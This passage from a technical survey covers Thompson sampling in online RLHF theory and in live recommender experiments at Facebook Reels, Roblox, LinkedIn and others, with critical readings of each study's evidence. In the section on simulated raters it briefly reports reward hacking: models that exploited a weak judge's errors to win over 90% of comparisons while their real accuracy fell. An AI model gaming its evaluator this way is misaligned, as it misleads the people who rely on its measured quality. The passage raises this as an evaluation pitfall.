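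*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) analyses problems with several steps, such as conversations. In each round, the algorithm draws a value function from the posterior, finds the best policy under it, and compares its result with that of the previous round's policy. Each policy therefore appears at most twice, once as the new policy and once as the opponent, so the total regret is about twice that of the new policies alone.

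As in the earlier Bayesian bounds, the drawn value function and the true one have the same distribution given the history. The expected regret of a new policy is therefore the average amount by which the drawn function overestimates that policy's value. Feng and Fu show that these overestimates add up to order √T if the eluder dimension of the prediction errors is small.

The assumptions are strong. The algorithm needs exact draws from the posterior, which Feng and Fu call the computational bottleneck. They also have to enlarge the set of candidate functions to include averages over every possible posterior, and the bound can then grow linearly with T even if the original set is finite.

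The bound is also proportional to a constant κ, where 1/κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. Feng and Fu give κ as 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but the slope of that curve never exceeds ¼, so κ must be at least 4. If total rewards can differ by 10, κ is about 22,000. It is this large because a response that is far better than another almost always wins, so the choices provide little information about the size of the difference.

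Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner may not need to represent uncertainty at all. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, typically the version before this training. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward function f has the form

π(response) ∝ π₀(response) · e^(η·f(response)),

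where π₀ is the reference model and a higher η means a weaker penalty. The probability of a response therefore never falls below e^(−η) times its probability under the reference model. The penalty keeps every response in use, so it does the work of exploration. With a policy based on the best current estimate and an opponent drawn from the reference model, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

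This regret subtracts the penalty from the reward, and the bound contains a factor of e^η. With η = 1, each response keeps at least 37% of its original probability. With η = 10, it may keep only 1/22,000 of it, and the bound is much weaker. The theorem also does not cover the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, which penalises distance from a moving average of the model's recent weights. That average can drift far from the original model.

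### Simulated raters and real ones

In all the preference experiments with language models described here, another model made the choices. Simulation lets researchers run several methods on hundreds of thousands of choices at little cost. It also gives the learner advantages it would not have if people made the choices.

Both Google experiments draw each simulated choice from the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner's reward model assumes the same formula. Real groups can violate it. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. The simulators therefore cannot produce such cycles, although Wu and colleagues' theory allows for them.

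The simulated choices in the 2024 experiment were noisy, and the simulator gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time, about as often as a rater who picks the better response with probability 0.74. This noise is independent from one choice to the next, whereas a real rater who favours long or flattering responses repeats the same error across many prompts. An ensemble that treats that rater's choices as independent evidence becomes too confident. When Liu and colleagues replaced their deterministic reward model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results varied more.

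Selecting pairs by disagreement could also make the raters' work harder. In a simulator, the chance of an error depends only on the difference in reward, and every choice counts as the same amount of work. A person may need much longer to compare two detailed arguments than two short answers, and may make more mistakes. If the selected pairs take longer to compare, a tenfold reduction in choices would save less than nine-tenths of the raters' time.

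The Google experiments also use the same simulator for training and for measuring the final win rates, so a language model that learned to exploit the simulator's errors would appear to improve. Oh and colleagues found this problem with a weak judge. Some of their models won more than 90% of comparisons with the original, while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points. Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger simulator, which makes this failure less likely, but a win rate from the same simulator could not reveal it.

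Online learning also has to wait for raters, because the algorithm needs the results of each batch before it can select the next pairs. With batches of 64, 20,000 choices take 313 rounds. If each round took an hour, training would last at least 13 days. Offline training needs ten times as many choices, but any number of raters could make them at the same time.

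## Recommendation services and their users

A recommendation service can measure how real people respond when an algorithm explores. But live tests show users untried recommendations, so researchers often replay old logs instead. In a replay, the algorithm chooses among recommendations that the service has already made, and the log records whether the user clicked.

### Replayed visits

Chapelle and Li's 2011 study, which revived interest in Thompson sampling, used simulations and logged data rather than live users. For display advertising, they used real page visits and advertisements from Yahoo but simulated the clicks. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.8%, compared with 5.0% for greedy choice and 32% for random choice. For news, they replayed 34 million visits in which Yahoo had picked an article at random from a pool of about 20. They could count only the visits where the algorithm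 picked the same article Yahoo had shown, about 1.7 million. When the algorithms received new data only once an hour, Thompson sampling got significantly more clicks than the other methods.

Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, attached an epinet to a recommender. Their network turns the descriptions of the user and the item into two lists of numbers of equal length, then multiplies them entry by entry to get a third list that represents how well the user and item match. The main network predicts the user's response from all three lists. The epinet takes the same lists as input, together with a five-coordinate index z that the system draws anew for each visit. An ordinary epinet would use the main network's last hidden layer instead of these lists, but Zhu and Van Roy argue that this layer has lost much of the information about the match.

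Tests of the system used two sets of logs. The first comes from Microsoft's news service. Each entry lists several articles shown together and marks the ones the user clicked. The algorithm picks one of these articles, so the log always shows whether the user clicked it. The second, KuaiRec, covers 1,411 users and 3,327 short videos and has a response for nearly every user-video pair, so the algorithm can recommend any video. Each run had 375,000 news visits or 6,000 video recommendations. In the table, every method except the last uses the best of several standard networks.

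| Method | Click rate, news | News visits to reach a click rate of 0.2 | Average rating, videos | Recommendations to reach a rating of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.182 | Never reached | 2.42 | 4,500 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.209 | 142,000 | 2.55 | 2,400 |
| Ordinary epinet | 0.219 | 145,000 | 2.58 | 2,100 |
| Zhu and Van Roy's network | 0.228 | 62,000 | 2.62 | 1,700 |

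The new network raised the click rate by 9% and the average rating by 3% compared with the ensemble. For users not seen in training, it beat the best earlier method by 6% on both datasets. It also reached the target levels with 56% fewer news visits and 29% fewer video recommendations.

On news, about half of the rise in the click rate comes from replacing the ensemble with an ordinary epinet, and the rest comes from the new way of representing users and items. The ordinary epinet needed slightly more visits than the ensemble to reach the target, so the 56% reduction in visits depends on the new representation. Zhu and Van Roy did not test an ensemble with that representation.

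The saving in computation is clearer. The ensemble chose articles about as quickly as the new network but took five times as long to train. Neural Thompson sampling, which estimates uncertainty from the network's gradients, would have needed a matrix of more than seven terabytes for the news problem. A version restricted to the last layer still took at least ten times as long per decision on news and more than 100 times as long on videos.

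Every algorithm in these experiments started without data, whereas a real service would first train on its history and have less to explore. Microsoft's recommender had also already removed most of the poor choices from the news articles.

### New videos on Facebook

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first live test of an epinet in a recommendation service. The test aimed to improve how Facebook Reels recommends new videos. These videos have little data of their own, so a greedy system may underrate some and never show them. Data also accumulate slowly, because only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like.

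In Reels, several sources propose candidate videos, and a separate ranking model decides which of them users see, with some places reserved for new videos. Jeon and colleagues changed one source, which serves around 120 million users a day. Their A/B test ran for five days with two randomly chosen groups of about 12 million users each. The control group's source proposed the videos with the highest single estimates, while the test group's source used Thompson sampling with an epinet.

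The production version differs from textbook Thompson sampling in several ways:

- For each request, it draws one five-coordinate index and proposes several videos, all chosen under the same sampled model.
- The model trains once an hour, starting from its previous weights, so it never computes a posterior.
- The epinet learns only whether people watched enough of a video, while the rest of the system also learns from likes, shares and viewing time.
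- The ranking model can reject any proposal, so the index influences what users see but does not determine it.

New videos, which Jeon and colleagues define as those with fewer than 10,000 impressions, received 17% more impressions in the test group. An impression is a video being on screen for at least a quarter of a second. The increase went mainly to the videos with the fewest impressions, while those closer to 10,000 lost some. Likes per impression rose most for the least-shown videos. The share of views that reached the end rose at every level of exposure. A measure of how much of a video people watched also improved, but less clearly.

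Jeon and colleagues plot 95% intervals for these three measures in nine exposure groups, but give no interval for the 17%. With 27 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant even if the epinet had no effect. Several clear improvements in the same direction are hard to explain by chance. The results cover only new videos, so the three measures would not show whether these videos displaced older ones that people liked more.

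It is also unclear how much the index contributed, because the test group's source had both an additional prediction network and the epinet, while the control group's had neither. A fairer control would have kept the additional network and removed only the variation between indices.

### Old data and new items

A large service usually serves many users with the same model for minutes or hours before updating it with their responses. During this time, an upper-confidence method would recommend the same item to every similar user. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each user, so it spreads its choices over the plausible items.

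Chapelle and Li compared the effect of delayed data on Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence method in a simulation with ten items and a million decisions. When data arrived after every decision, regret was 9,105 for Thompson sampling and 24,145 for the upper-confidence method. With updates every 100 decisions, regret rose by 27% and 54%, respectively. With updates every 1,000, it was 6.5 times as high as with immediate data for Thompson sampling and 9.4 times as high for the other method. Items were also replaced after an average of 10,000 decisions, so the slowest updates left new items untested for a good part of that time.

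Delays make the prior for a new item much more important. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the gaming platform Roblox, which uses Thompson sampling to choose a game's thumbnail. Suppose the current thumbnail leads people to play 5% of the time, and a new one starts with a uniform prior. A draw for the new thumbnail exceeds 0.05 with probability 0.95, so it gets 95% of the traffic until the next update, which may be hours away.

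In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, this happened to a new item with a success rate of 1% when the best existing item had 9%. Over ten batches of 10,000 decisions, the uniform prior produced 763 fewer successes than their best alternative. Nearly all of this loss came from the first batch with the new item, when about 9,100 decisions went to it at an expected loss of 0.08 successes each.

They solve this by choosing the prior so that the new item's draw beats the current winner's with a set probability, such as 10%. For a winner with a 5% success rate over 100,000 impressions, their production settings give the new thumbnail a prior with a mean of about 4.7% and the weight of 10,000 impressions. A thumbnail with a true rate of 6% would typically need about 3,000 real impressions to overtake the winner.

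Zhao and colleagues tested this on live users for 20 days. They assigned whole games to the groups because all the players of a game supply data to the same algorithm. The control algorithm also used Thompson sampling, but it erased all of a game's thumbnail data whenever a new thumbnail arrived. With a starting probability of 10%, the rate at which impressions led to a sufficiently long play session rose by 0.19% (p = 0.016). The share of impressions that went to thumbnails that did not turn out to be the best fell from 64.1% to 50.6%. If the two figures cover the same impressions, the winning thumbnails were only about 1.4% better than the others on average, which would explain why the large shift in traffic had so little effect.

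The test does not show whether the gain came from the new prior or from keeping the old data. The prior also doesn't match how new thumbnails perform. They eventually won in about 72% of cases, so Thompson sampling with an accurate prior would have given them far more than 10% of the traffic at first. A starting probability of 3% worked about as well as 10%, but Roblox launched the 10% version, partly because game developers could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt that their new thumbnails were not getting a fair trial.

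### Budgets and items that run out

The standard algorithm chooses the best action for each user separately, which is impossible if users compete for a shared budget. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn handles this for its own marketing. A neural network estimates how much showing a promotion would change each person's behaviour, and the system samples the network's last-layer weights from a Laplace approximation. It then solves one optimisation problem under the sampled values to allocate hundreds of promotions among tens of millions of users.

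In a live A/B test, the new system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.2% (p = 0.041). That p-value corresponds to a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 14%, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The test covered the whole system, including a new prediction model and the new allocation method, so it doesn't measure the effect of Thompson sampling alone.

A user can also run out of good items. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a university quiz app that never repeats a question to the same person. The method groups the questions and draws a success rate for each group. It then divides the draw by a penalty that grows as the user exhausts that group or as the day's quiz fills with questions from it. The model updates once a day.

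A 25-day test of the method had 713 registered participants, some of whom got random questions instead. The share of correct answers improved more over time with the method than with random questions. But a correct answer was also the reward, so the method may have learned which questions each person found easy. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since a greedy method might have learned the same thing.

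*PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a series of live experiments at Pinterest comparing a neural bandit with a rule that gives a bonus to items with few impressions. In some parts of the service, the engineers chose the rule because it was simpler and easier to interpret.

### Exploration that helps the control group

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups' algorithms often train on the same data. If only one group explores, its users get the worse recommendations that exploration can produce, but the other group's algorithm also learns from the results. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

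This error can reverse the result of a test. Greedy choice often gets stuck on an inferior arm when it runs alone, but if it shares data with a group that explores, it can soon identify the best arm without exploring itself. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that sharing data with a suitable exploring algorithm reduces the regret of greedy choice from linear growth to a constant. The exploring algorithm's regret still grows with the logarithm of the horizon, so greedy choice looks better in the test, although it would do worse if the service used it for everyone.

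Li, Wang and Wang suggest a check for services that introduce a new algorithm gradually. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration. Sharing data is less of a problem when both algorithms explore enough. In their simulations of two Thompson samplers with different priors, the one with the better prior still had lower average regret, though a single test identified it less reliably.

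Brennan and colleagues found signs of symbiosis bias in a live test that assigned whole countries to either a new algorithm or the control. The new algorithm promoted recently published content, and users in the control countries also watched more of it, especially where their tastes overlapped with those in the test countries. This pattern is a correlation across countries, so other similarities between them could have contributed.

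The Reels test had the same weakness, because both groups' models trained on data pooled from many sources. Jeon and colleagues argue that little information passed between the groups, since the model represented individual users very differently. But the split was random, so people in the test group resembled the control group as much as they resembled one another. If the data did not improve predictions for the other group, they would hardly have improved them within the test group. If the data did help, the control group benefited too, and the test probably understated the value of exploration.

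One remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's data. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, did this at Meta with an upper-confidence method for short videos. For the first three weeks, the groups shared their training data, and the exploring group played more videos than the control group, but its lead then shrank. When the researchers separated the data for the next two weeks, the lead grew again, to around 0.5%. This pattern fits with the control group having benefited from the exploration, but the initial rise could also reflect the novelty of the recommendations. Separate training also leaves each model with less data, which may harm one algorithm more than the other.

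When two groups of users choose from the same catalogue, a video that one group makes popular counts as discovered for both, even if their training data are separate. To measure whether exploration helps more videos find an audience, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore divide the videos as well as the users, and show each group only its own share. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a live test of this kind with about ten million recent videos. Exploration increased the number of videos that reached a given audience size, while overall user engagement fell by 0.05%.
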